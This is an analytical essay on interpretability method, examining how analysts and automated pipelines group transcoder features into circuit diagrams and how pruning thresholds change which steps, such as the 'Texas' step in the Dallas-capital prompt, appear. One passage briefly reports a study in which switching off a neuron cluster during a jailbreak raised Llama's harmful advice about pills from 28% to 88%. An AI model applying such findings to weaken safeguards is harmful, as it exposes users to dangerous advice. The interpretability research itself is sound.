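Ameisen and colleagues describe manual grouping as an ad hoc way around these problems that has been quite helpful but is labour-intensive and probably loses information. Smaller transcoders might learn more general features, but they would capture less of the model's computation. The researchers expect a better solution to come from hierarchical methods, in which general and specific features exist side by side, and mention "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders as one recent proposal.

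Grouping can also hide differences that matter. The researchers could describe the features for addition precisely because they could test each one on every problem with two numbers below 100. They found groups of features with specialised roles that built on each other. For ordinary language, they think they are probably lumping features with different roles under broad labels such as "harmful request". A single "Texas" box might likewise contain some features that identify the state from a city and others that help retrieve facts about the state.

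### How grouping changes an arrow

Once the groups are fixed, the strength of the arrow between two of them follows from a formula. For a source group *S* and a target group *T*, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} f_i \sum_{j \in S} A'_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in T} f_i}$$

where *A′*<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection from source feature *j* to target feature *i*. The paper's name for the weight *f*<sub>i</sub> is "frac_external", which suggests the fraction of feature *i*'s input that comes from outside its own group. On that reading, the formula adds up the input that each target feature receives from the source group, then takes a weighted average over the target features. A feature that gets most of its input from other members of its own group counts for less.

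Suppose that "say Austin" contains only two features, with external fractions of 0.8 and 0.4, and that they receive 0.5 and 0.1 from the "Dallas" group. All these numbers are invented. The strength of the shortcut is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.4} = \frac{0.44}{1.2} \approx 0.37$$

If the analyst leaves the second feature out of the group, the strength rises to 0.50. If the analyst leaves out the first feature instead, the strength is 0.10. The connections between individual features are the same in all three cases. Because the researchers draw arrows only between groups with strong connections, a decision about one feature could determine whether the shortcut appears in the diagram.

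The formula sums over source features, so adding a source feature with a positive connection makes the arrow stronger. Adding a target feature can make the arrow stronger or weaker, depending on whether that feature receives more or less than the average.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a different formula, in which the strength of an arrow is the plain sum of the connections between the features in the two groups. With the same invented numbers, the shortcut would have a strength of 0.6. Leaving out the second feature would lower it to 0.5, whereas the same change strengthens the arrow under the earlier formula.

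### Suppressing the groups

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas diagram on the original model. They first suppressed one group at a time, using a steering factor of −2. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%.

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are state capitals but not the capital of Texas. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. These results fit the diagram well, because each intervention disrupted one of the two parallel paths and left the other mostly intact.

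Suppressing a group did not always change the answer, and in one of the five published tests "Austin" kept a probability of 91%. A group can therefore appear in the diagram even if this answer hardly depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues defend including such parts by arguing that several mechanisms often contribute to a result in parallel, so a mechanism can matter without being strictly necessary.

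Suppressing "Dallas" cannot distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut, because both start from "Dallas". A better test is to keep "Dallas" unchanged and alter only the intermediate step.

### Swapping Texas for California

To run this test, Lindsey and colleagues needed features for another state. They analysed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" in the same way and got a matching diagram, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

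They repeated the experiment with features from four other prompts, using a steering factor of −2 for the "Texas" features each time. The table gives the factor for the replacement features.

| Place named in the other prompt | Group swapped in | Steering factor | Model's top answer on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
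| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

The swaps are strong evidence that the grouping reflects something real in the model, because the diagram predicted a particular word for each swap and the model produced it all five times. If the "California" group had represented only American places in general, the model probably would not have produced the right capital. The groups also came from separate prompts, so the "California" features were not chosen to fit the Dallas graph.

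The last three swaps needed much stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for a province, a country or an empire fit less naturally into a mechanism for U.S. states. This explanation is plausible, though the researchers choose the strength of each intervention.

### What the swap leaves untested

The swap treats each group as a unit, so it cannot show that every feature belongs there. If only three of ten features in the "Texas" group produced the effect, swapping those three would give the same answer as swapping all ten. The test could also succeed if the group lacked a relevant feature. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they typically change whole groups and check only the direction of the effects. In principle, the graphs also predict the effect of changing any single feature.

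Researchers could test more directly which features belong in a group by swapping one feature at a time or random halves of the group. They could also ask a second analyst to group the same graph independently, then run the swap with both groupings. If both produced "Sacramento", the finding would not depend on the first analyst's judgment, but the test would not show which grouping was better.

The swap also reveals little about how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Suppose a "say Austin" feature normally receives an input of 3 from "Texas" and 1 from "Dallas" through the shortcut (again, the numbers are invented). Switching "Texas" off would leave the input of 1, which might be enough to keep the feature active. A steering factor of −2 turns the input from "Texas" into −6, so the total is −5 and the feature switches off. The answer "Sacramento" therefore shows only that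 a large enough change to the intermediate step can override the shortcut.

### What nobody measured

Ameisen and colleagues did not try to quantify how coherent their groups are. They left readers to verify that the groupings are sensible, which the interactive graphs make possible. This is slow, however; Anthropic said in its announcement that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

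The researchers also deliberately left the sufficiency of the drawn parts unmeasured, because those parts often omit the necessary but "boring" features.

A low score is not necessarily a failure. If the drawn part of the Dallas graph accounted for only a third of the influence on "Austin", the rest might come from dull features that any factual question activates, or from an important mechanism that the analyst missed or could not interpret. Without a score, a reader doesn't know how large the undrawn part is. A score and a list of the omitted features would let readers judge whether those features are dull.

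Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could decide what to leave out in a more principled way by studying a family of related prompts and setting aside the features present in all of them. For arithmetic, this would remove the features that merely identify the subject as arithmetic. For the prompts about Dallas, Oakland and Savannah, it would probably remove much of "capital" and "say a capital", because every prompt asks for a capital. Those two groups are half of the explanation in the Dallas diagram. Which features are boring would therefore still depend on the family the analyst chose.

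### Human experts in later work

Human experts also grouped features by hand for the newer *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which describes circuits in Google's open model Gemma-3-4B. The authors argue that a circuit annotated by people is still the most accurate and interpretable description of a model's mechanism, even though partly automated methods exist. They used per-layer transcoders and often found many near-duplicate visual features in one graph, which makes grouping even more necessary.

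The analyst also chooses which images to use when labelling features. For a graph about a picture of a sea otter, the researchers examined the features on 30 more images of sea otters and found that this made the features much easier to interpret. It could also make a broad feature look too specific. A feature that responds to any wet, furry animal would respond to all 30 images, and an analyst would need pictures of other animals to notice that it isn't specific to sea otters.

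The paper includes a swap much like the one for Texas and California. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features for Earth. The later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth. However, the researchers intervened in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, while Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. The Mars experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how the original model works. The researchers also acknowledge that finding circuits takes substantial human effort, which makes the circuits difficult to evaluate quantitatively.

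## The same kind of prompt grouped by machine

Since November 2025, three research teams have automated the grouping step and tested their methods on questions like the one about Dallas. A program applies the same rules to every graph and can group hundreds of them, more than an analyst would have time to read. How much the automated groups add to the evidence from hand-made groups depends on where the rules came from and how the teams judged the results.

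### Three ways to form groups

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, sort features by their response to a few related prompts. They use Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. The method has five steps:

1. The program keeps the most influential features, which together carry 95% of the influence in the graph.
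2. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five "probe prompts" about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. The program records where each feature is most active in each probe and how concentrated its activity is.
4. Fixed rules give each feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" is a "say X" feature. Features with diffuse activity represent relationships, and most others represent broader concepts.
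5. Each feature takes its name from the content word on which it is most active. A "say X" feature takes its name from a content word within seven tokens of its peak. Features with the same role and name form a group.

The probes help with features that a single prompt leaves ambiguous. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is active only on "is". In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)". But the feature is also active just before "Austin", so an analyst might have preferred "say a capital city".

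Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do without a transcoder and group the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They keep the neurons with the largest effects on the five likeliest next tokens. For each neuron and prompt, they then compute two lists of numbers. The input list gives each prompt token's contribution to the neuron's activity, and the output list gives the neuron's contribution to each candidate next token. Let *a* be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists and *b* the similarity between their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The neurons' similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

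$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

*s* is high only if both lists match. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, *s* is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions have a similarity of zero. The program averages *s* over the prompts on which both neurons appear. It then divides the neurons into groups using spectral clustering, a standard technique. The researchers set the number of groups by hand and used 64 for the capital-city prompts.

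Language models label the groups. One model writes several candidate descriptions of a group, and another predicts the group's numbers from each description. The program keeps the description that gives the best predictions, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the results into a short label.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses GPT-5 mini to both label and group features. The graphs again come from Gemma-2-2B, this time with per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and proposes groups. In a second pass it assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, and in a third it merges, renames or drops groups. It receives no information about the graph's edges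 or the features' layers and positions. The process costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

### Agreement with the human groups

Birardi and Paulo obtain eight groups on the Dallas prompt. Six have close counterparts in the hand-made diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the other two are "Austin" and "Say (Texas)". The two graphs come from different models, so only the group names can be compared.

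Neuronpedia hosts a human-annotated Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B that can be compared with the automatic one. The human version has 21 features in five groups, and the automatic version has 458 in eight. In the June 2026 paper, the automatic version scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on the Dallas graph alone, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version. An earlier summary of the method (November 2025) gave the same 0.83 and 0.53 as averages over two capital-city graphs, although its table lists a replacement score of about 0.57 for each graph.

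Both scores depend only on which features are in the diagram, so they don't measure the quality of the grouping. Moving a feature from "Texas" to "Austin" would leave them unchanged. Including more features usually raises the scores, and the automatic version includes more than 20 times as many.

The 2026 paper adds interventions, which are more informative. For each of the other 49 states, the researchers took a question about its capital, suppressed that state's features and activated features from the Dallas graph. The answer changed to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the human-chosen features, the answer changed to "Austin" for none of the states. Each intervention activated about 4 features with the human groups and about 97 with the automatic ones, so similar success rates do not mean that the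 groups contain the same features. The automatic method chose which features to suppress in every condition, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand.

Arora and colleagues compare a language model's labels with human ones, using eight groups of neurons that researchers had selected by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model each described the groups, and a second language model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' values. On inputs, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the language model's. On outputs, it was 0.65 and 0.81. The language model's scores come from the best of 20 attempts, which gives it an advantage. The comparison uses groups selected by people, so it doesn't test the clustering.

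The most important difference between the groupings is that the hand-made groups keep "Dallas" and "Texas" apart, while the automatic method puts them in one cluster labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching this cluster off reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. This confirms that the neurons matter, but it cannot show that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, because the cluster covers both steps. The similarity formula is a likely reason for the merger. Neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both trace back to the token "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their lists look alike even if one set activates the other.

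*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses 15 human-annotated graphs from the public library, none of which concerns a capital city. The main test gives a language model a description of a group and asks it to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. The model succeeded 67% of the time for human groups, 81% for machine groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 93% for machine groups made from the whole graph. In a second test, which uses text excerpts, the human groups and the machine groups from the top 50 features both scored 82%.

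The first test favours the machine in two ways. GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions, and the test uses the same kind of description, whereas a human analyst may group features by their place in the graph. The nine wrong options also come from ungrouped features, which include many relevant ones when a human analyst has grouped 34 features but are mostly irrelevant when a machine has sorted the whole graph. This could explain much of the rise from 81% to 93%. Neither test measures whether people and machines put the same features together.

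The result for capital cities is more persuasive. On 100 questions, half about U.S. states and half about countries, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate place in 97. A manual check of the other three graphs found that the pipeline had missed relevant features in two and that the third had none. Suppressing the intermediate-place groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. A "Texas" group is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one analyst or one prompt, at least for questions of this form. But the evidence covers only one group per graph and does not show that the rest of each diagram is right.

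### Methods tuned on familiar examples

A method tuned until it groups the Dallas prompt sensibly will tend to do well on that prompt. Birardi and Paulo based their four roles on the kinds of group in published case studies, so "say X" was one of the roles from the start. They developed the method on state-capital prompts and acknowledge that it might be overfitted to them. They also refined the thresholds on pilot circuits before fixing them for the main experiment.

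The researchers say in their limitations section that they did not formally test how sensitive the results are to changes of 10–20% in these thresholds. They do report a partial check in an appendix, where moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. This suggests that the roles assigned to features don't depend much on the exact cut-offs, but it doesn't test the choice of four roles. When the researchers applied standard clustering methods to the same measurements, they found between 8 and 13 types of feature.

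To test for overfitting, they ran the unchanged method on three other kinds of question. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer. The random sets match the labelled groups in number of features and in layers, and the influential sets match them in total influence.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
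| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The result for books is good evidence that the method works beyond capitals. However, the rates for labelled groups count the best result from seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths. With all the groups and a fixed strength of 20, the rate for state capitals was 31.4%, so more than half of the successes depended on trying other settings for that pair. The random sets had three attempts per pair and the same search over strengths. (Single random sets reportedly succeeded 4.6% of the time on state capitals, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% for the best of three, but both figures are far below 31.4%.)

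The comparison with influential features also changed during the project. In an early version for the Dallas graph, these features succeeded for 63–82% of states, about as often as the labelled groups. The researchers then noticed that the comparison used group labels from their own method. Without the labels, the rates fell to 2–12%.

Early work on the method compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland and found that they shared many features. When the researchers later compared all pairs of states, this pair ranked at about the 93rd percentile, and the averages were 10–15 percentage points lower than first reported.

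Arora and colleagues likewise used the capital-city prompts both to choose their clustering formula and to validate the whole system. They picked the formula that gave balanced, coherent clusters and rarely mixed neurons with opposing effects. These criteria are reasonable but do not refer to the human groups. The researchers also applied the system to a jailbreak that leads Llama to give dangerous advice about pills, which had no human grouping to imitate. Switching off one cluster of 13 neurons raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%.

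*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* does its tuning in the written instructions, which tell GPT-5 mini to prefer specific names such as "say California" and to keep groups that represent an intermediate reasoning step. The paper uses the Dallas prompt to illustrate the right level of detail, with neighbouring southern states merged and Texas kept separate. The 97 successes therefore partly show that GPT-5 mini can follow instructions suited to this kind of prompt. The prompt also indicates which state to expect, a problem that blinded annotation would address.

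### Where the analyst's choices went

All three methods have the important advantage of preventing an analyst from regrouping a single graph until it looks right. Other choices are made in code or instructions instead, so they affect every graph, and each method also adds new choices.

| | Birardi and Paulo | Arora and colleagues | *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and model | Cross-layer transcoder features, Gemma-2-2B | MLP neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Per-layer transcoder features, Gemma-2-2B |
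| Graphs | 82, from four kinds of question | A set of capital-city prompts, with interventions on three | 15 with human groups, 100 on capitals, 1,000 from Wikipedia |
| Choices moved into code or instructions | Role thresholds, list of 87 function words | Similarity formula | Rules on relevance, detail and naming |
| Choices added | Probe prompts, combination of groups in each swap | Number of clusters, set of prompts to cluster together | Annotating model, number of features to group |

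A choice written into code is easier to inspect than an analyst's intuition, but a bad one does more damage because it is repeated on every similar prompt. GPT-5 mini is instructed to treat groups for grammar or sentence structure as mostly pointless unless the prompt is about them. If the model being studied relies on sentence structure in an unexpected way, the finished diagram would probably leave that mechanism out.

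The researcher still chooses the unit, and this choice can change the diagram considerably. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* ran the same pipeline on MLP neurons for the 100 capital-city prompts. The pipeline grouped 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, only the transcoder version had a "Vermont" group.

The researchers suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. The descriptions may also be at fault, since they rely on the text around the point where a neuron is active. Arora and colleagues found that, after the first three layers of Llama, the eight preceding tokens no longer explain a neuron's activity well, so their input lists cover the whole prompt. The "Vermont" group could be missing because of the neurons, the way GPT-5 mini described them, or both.

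### Why a repeatable grouping can still be wrong

Running a program twice on the same graph tests whether the procedure is stable, but not whether the groups match the steps of the model's computation, since a biased rule will give the same wrong answer each time.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* applied its pipeline to about 200 addition prompts and produced 1,885 groups, most with names such as "digit 1" and "plus sign". A language model judged that only 12 groups had names describing an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of these graphs, the score was 87% on the test of picking a group's member from ten features. The groups were coherent enough that a reader could easily tell what belonged in them, but they did not explain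 how the model adds.

A label can also be right on one prompt and wrong on another. Arora and colleagues describe one cluster as suppressing southern capitals, and switching it off on the Dallas prompt did raise "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. But on the prompt whose answer is Atlanta, also a southern capital, switching it off left "Atlanta" at 26.6%, lower than the roughly 34% that remained after they switched off clusters for unrelated places such as Massachusetts. Two tables in the paper's appendix also appear to describe the same clusters but label number 13 differently, as "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other.

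Birardi and Paulo report similar problems with their groups. When they activated the "Kansas" group on a question about Vermont, the model answered with Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. They conclude that the group seems to represent cities in Kansas in general. They also checked features that appear in two graphs from the same kind of question. The rules put 7% of these features into unrelated groups in the two graphs for state capitals, and 40% for books. The researchers attribute the higher figure mainly to trouble matching literary names such as "Anna Karenina".

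### Searching for interesting graphs

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also reports a first trial of the broad search it proposes, on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. The researchers kept only snippets where Gemma-2-2B's top prediction was the true next word, with a probability of at most 80%, and they excluded function words and fragments. Only a few percent of candidates passed, so the 1,000 were already an unusual set.

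After the pipeline annotated the graphs, a second language model, GPT-5.4, rated each one from 1 to 10 on five kinds of interest. The researchers used the ratings to pick ten graphs for manual review, and present two of them. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" leads to "Fork", and groups related to rivers are active although the prompt does not mention water. Because the model sometimes continues with "Fork of the Flathead River", the researchers suggest that it is planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common river name, so river features help predict "Fork" itself. An intervention could help distinguish these explanations. In the other graph, several Academy Award categories are active at once before the model predicts "Animated".

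At best, these two graphs are existence proofs. The rating instructions also define what counts as interesting partly by published case studies, including the hidden "Texas" step, the parallel paths in addition and features shared between languages. A search that uses them will tend to find more examples of known mechanisms, although one of the five ratings covers any other notable structure.

Selecting for surprise can also favour errors. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 graphs contain an unusual mechanism and the judge flags 8 of them. If faulty labels make just 2% of the other 990 look unusual, the judge will flag about 20 more, and most of the flagged graphs will be mistakes. Manual review can catch some of these mistakes, but to learn what the judge missed, the researchers would also have to review a random sample of the graphs with low ratings.

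## Pruning thresholds: one acronym graph, then seventy prompts

An analyst or a program can group only the features that pruning leaves in the graph. At the default threshold of 80%, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten, and no theory favours 80% over 70% or 90%. A different threshold could add a step to a published mechanism or remove one. The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who published one acronym graph at four thresholds, and from a 2026 study that pruned the graphs of seventy prompts in several ways.

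### How the algorithm ranks nodes

The algorithm first replaces each edge weight with its absolute value, then divides it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that every node's input weights add up to 1. In the resulting matrix *A*, the entry in row *t* and column *s* is the share of node *t*'s input that comes from node *s*.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If feature X supplies half of feature P's input and P supplies three-quarters of the output's, the path from X through P to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The entries of *A* cover paths with one edge, those of *A*² cover paths with two edges, and so on. Adding them all up gives

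$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each entry of *B* is the total strength of all paths from one node to another. A node's influence is its total for the output. If the graph has several output tokens, the algorithm averages over them, weighting each token by its probability.

The algorithm then sorts the nodes from highest to lowest influence and keeps a running total. At a threshold of 80%, it keeps nodes while the running total is at most 80% of the sum for all nodes. This sum counts a path more than once, because a path through three features adds to the influence of all three. A graph pruned at 80% therefore doesn't necessarily explain 80% of the output.

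The algorithm then prunes edges. It recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

Researchers also choose how to weight the output tokens. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares a model's graphs before and after an edit to a fact it has memorised. It gives all the weight to a single target token so that a node's influence means the same thing in both graphs. On a prompt with several likely next words, this could rank nodes differently from the standard average, and so produce a different pruned graph at the same threshold.

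### An intermediate step that comes and goes

Suppose that the graph for the Dallas prompt had only six nodes, with the invented influences below.

| Node | Influence | Running total | Kept at 0.7 | Kept at 0.8 | Kept at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Dallas" | 0.25 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Texas" | 0.14 | 0.79 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "capital" | 0.09 | 0.88 | No | No | Yes |
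| "state" | 0.07 | 0.95 | No | No | No |
| "Fact" | 0.05 | 1.00 | No | No | No |

Changing the pruning threshold changes the graph but not the model's computation. At 0.7, the graph contains only "Dallas" and "say Austin". If an edge joins them directly, a reader would conclude that the model uses a memorised shortcut. At 0.8, "Texas" also appears, and the model seems to reason in two steps. At 0.9, "capital" appears as well.

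The result also depends on how the rule treats the node that crosses the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues stop before that node. *DifFRACT* includes it, because it keeps the smallest set that reaches the threshold. In the example, *DifFRACT*'s rule keeps three, four and five nodes instead of two, three and four, so "Texas" remains even at 0.7. One extra node makes little difference to a graph of hundreds, but it could matter in a very small one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the early account of Birardi and Paulo's method, also keeps the smallest set, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

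If everything "Dallas" contributes to the answer passes through one intermediate "Texas" feature, that feature has at least as much influence as "Dallas", so pruning cannot remove it first. In the example, pruning can remove "Texas" before "Dallas" only because "Dallas" also has another route to the answer.

This protection weakens when a transcoder splits a concept into several features. Suppose two "Texas" features have an influence of 0.07 each, instead of one with 0.14. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm now keeps "say Austin", "Dallas" and "capital", with a running total of 0.74, and drops both "Texas" features. Together they would have outranked "capital", but the algorithm ranks them separately because grouping comes after pruning, so the analyst never sees a "Texas" group. Larger transcoders tend to split concepts more finely, so the same threshold can remove different concepts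 when the transcoder changes.

### What the ranking loses by dropping signs

With absolute values, an edge that increases a feature's activation counts the same as an equally strong edge that decreases it. This can make the ranking of nodes misleading.

In another invented example, which leaves out the tokens, the output receives +3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P receives +2 from feature X and +2 from feature Y, while Q receives +1 from X only. Y supplies half of P's input, so it accounts for half of P's effect on the output, or +1.5. X contributes +1.5 through P and −1 through Q, for a net effect of +0.5.

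The algorithm instead ranks X above Y. It gives the output's inputs weights of 0.75 for P and 0.25 for Q. X's influence is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.625, and Y's is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. At a threshold of 80%, the algorithm keeps P and X but removes Y, although Y raises the output three times as much as X.

Large opposing inputs can also make a useful small input look negligible. If a feature receives +10, −8.5 and +0.5, its net input is 2, and the +0.5 edge supplies a quarter of it. After the algorithm takes absolute values, that edge's share is 0.5 out of 19, or less than 3%.

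Dropping the signs is still reasonable, because a node with two strong but opposite effects could otherwise score close to zero and be pruned, even though both effects are part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues mention a simpler option, setting negative weights to zero. In the example, this would remove Q's influence altogether and hide that something suppresses the output. Dropping the signs affects only the ranking, since the published graphs still show which of the remaining edges are negative.

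Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted these changes better than a feature's direct edge to the output, and both predicted them better than the feature's activation. In a similar test of pairs of features, the correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect was 0.72. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which nodes matter more, at least on average, but neither test shows where to cut the list.

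### One acronym graph at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues published an example of one graph pruned at four thresholds. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". It resembles the "DAG" prompt but is a separate case.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
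| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness scores count every removed node as an error node, so they fall as pruning becomes stricter. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 4 percentage points. The next step removes 82 nodes and reduces completeness by 13 points, and the last removes 28 nodes and reduces it by 12. On average, a node removed in the last step reduces completeness by about ten times as much as one removed in the first.

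This is what one would expect if the ranking works, since pruning removes the weakest nodes first. The loss per node removed rises steadily, so 0.8 is not an obvious place to stop. One could equally defend 0.9 for a fuller account or 0.7 for a shorter one. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand, so it reflects their judgment of which paths are important.

The graph at a threshold of 0.9 has two and a half times as many nodes as the default graph, which has twice as many as the graph at 0.7. All four graphs come from a single ranking, so the larger ones contain every node in the smaller ones. The graphs can therefore differ only by omission, but the Dallas example shows that an omission can make two steps look like a shortcut.

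The table shows how many nodes remain at each threshold, but not whether the explanation changes. The 82 nodes that disappear between 0.9 and 0.8 might be near-duplicates of nodes that remain, in which case an analyst would draw the same diagram. They might also include the only features for some step. Ameisen and colleagues link to all four interactive graphs, so a reader could group the nodes in each one and compare the diagrams, though the comparison would cover only one short prompt about a made-up organisation.

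### Nodes that the analyst protects

Lindsey and colleagues tagged some "key nodes of interest" in the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs to protect them from the extra round of pruning, so the thresholds alone do not determine which nodes appear.

Tagging is reasonable because it stops an arbitrary cut-off from deleting a feature that a researcher has already found important. But it creates a difficulty because readers also use these graphs to check the researchers' conclusions. The paper presents the interactive graphs as more accurate than its simplified diagrams.

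A reader who doubts the "Texas" step might look for it in the interactive graph. If the researchers tagged the "Texas" features, they will appear there whatever their influence, so their presence is no evidence that they rank highly. In the six-node example, an analyst who tags "capital" and then prunes at 0.7 gets a graph with "say Austin", "Dallas" and "capital". The graph omits "Texas", which has more influence than "capital", and a reader can't tell that it was removed.

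The extra pruning therefore affects rival explanations more than the published one. A node that supports the researchers' account can survive because they recognised its importance and tagged it, but a node that supports a different account, which they may not have considered, survives only if its influence is high enough.

Readers can still check the text on which each remaining feature is active and whether the edges between two groups are strong. Tagging a node does not create an edge or change its sign. The intervention experiments don't depend on the published graph, since the researchers ran them on the original model. But readers cannot judge from the graph how prominent the published mechanism was among everything the software found.

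The description of the extra step doesn't list the tagged nodes or give the threshold. A list would let readers discount those nodes, and an unpruned version of each graph would let them repeat the pruning without tags. The published graphs also merge the error nodes from all layers into one per token position, so readers can see that part of the computation at a token is unexplained, but not at which layers.

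### Seventy prompts under several settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much graphs change when only the thresholds change. The study covers 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The prompts are short factual completions about capitals, arithmetic and trivia. For each one, the software computes a single attribution graph and prunes it with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, which are called settings here. Every edge then gets a stability score:

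$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep edge } e}{\text{number of settings}}$$

An edge with a score of 1 is in every pruned graph. Parekh calls these edges the core and proposes them as a consensus circuit because they do not depend on one analyst's choice. Other edges that appear under at least half of the settings are "contingent", and an analyst might report them as alternative pathways. The rest count as noise.

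The settings can be nested or non-nested. In a nested series, each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser one keeps. Parekh's example is (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), where the first number is the node threshold and the second the edge threshold. The edges that all three keep are simply those of the strictest setting, so the consensus adds nothing. (One passage says this correctly, while another says that the consensus equals the loosest setting, which is probably a slip.)

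To avoid this, Parekh varies the two thresholds in opposite directions. The setting (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps more nodes but a smaller share of the edges. With nine such settings, the average overlap between two pruned graphs, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two graphs with 100 edges each have an overlap of about 0.33 if they share 50.

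Parekh deliberately chose settings that would disagree, so the low overlap is expected. Overlap also depends on the graphs' sizes. A graph with 100 edges that lies entirely within a graph of 300 has an overlap of 0.33 too, although the larger graph only adds detail. The figures therefore don't show how far two analysts would differ if one used the default and the other moved the node threshold to 0.85.

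Another analysis compared three pruning settings and found that only 2.5% of edges (625) were in all three graphs, while 73% were in only one. According to an appendix that describes the same 625-edge core, the settings were nested. If so, the core is the strictest graph and the full collection is the loosest, and the 2.5% means that the strictest setting keeps one-fortieth as many edges as the loosest. The threshold then has a large effect on the graph's size, but the low overlap isn't a sign that the settings contradict each other.

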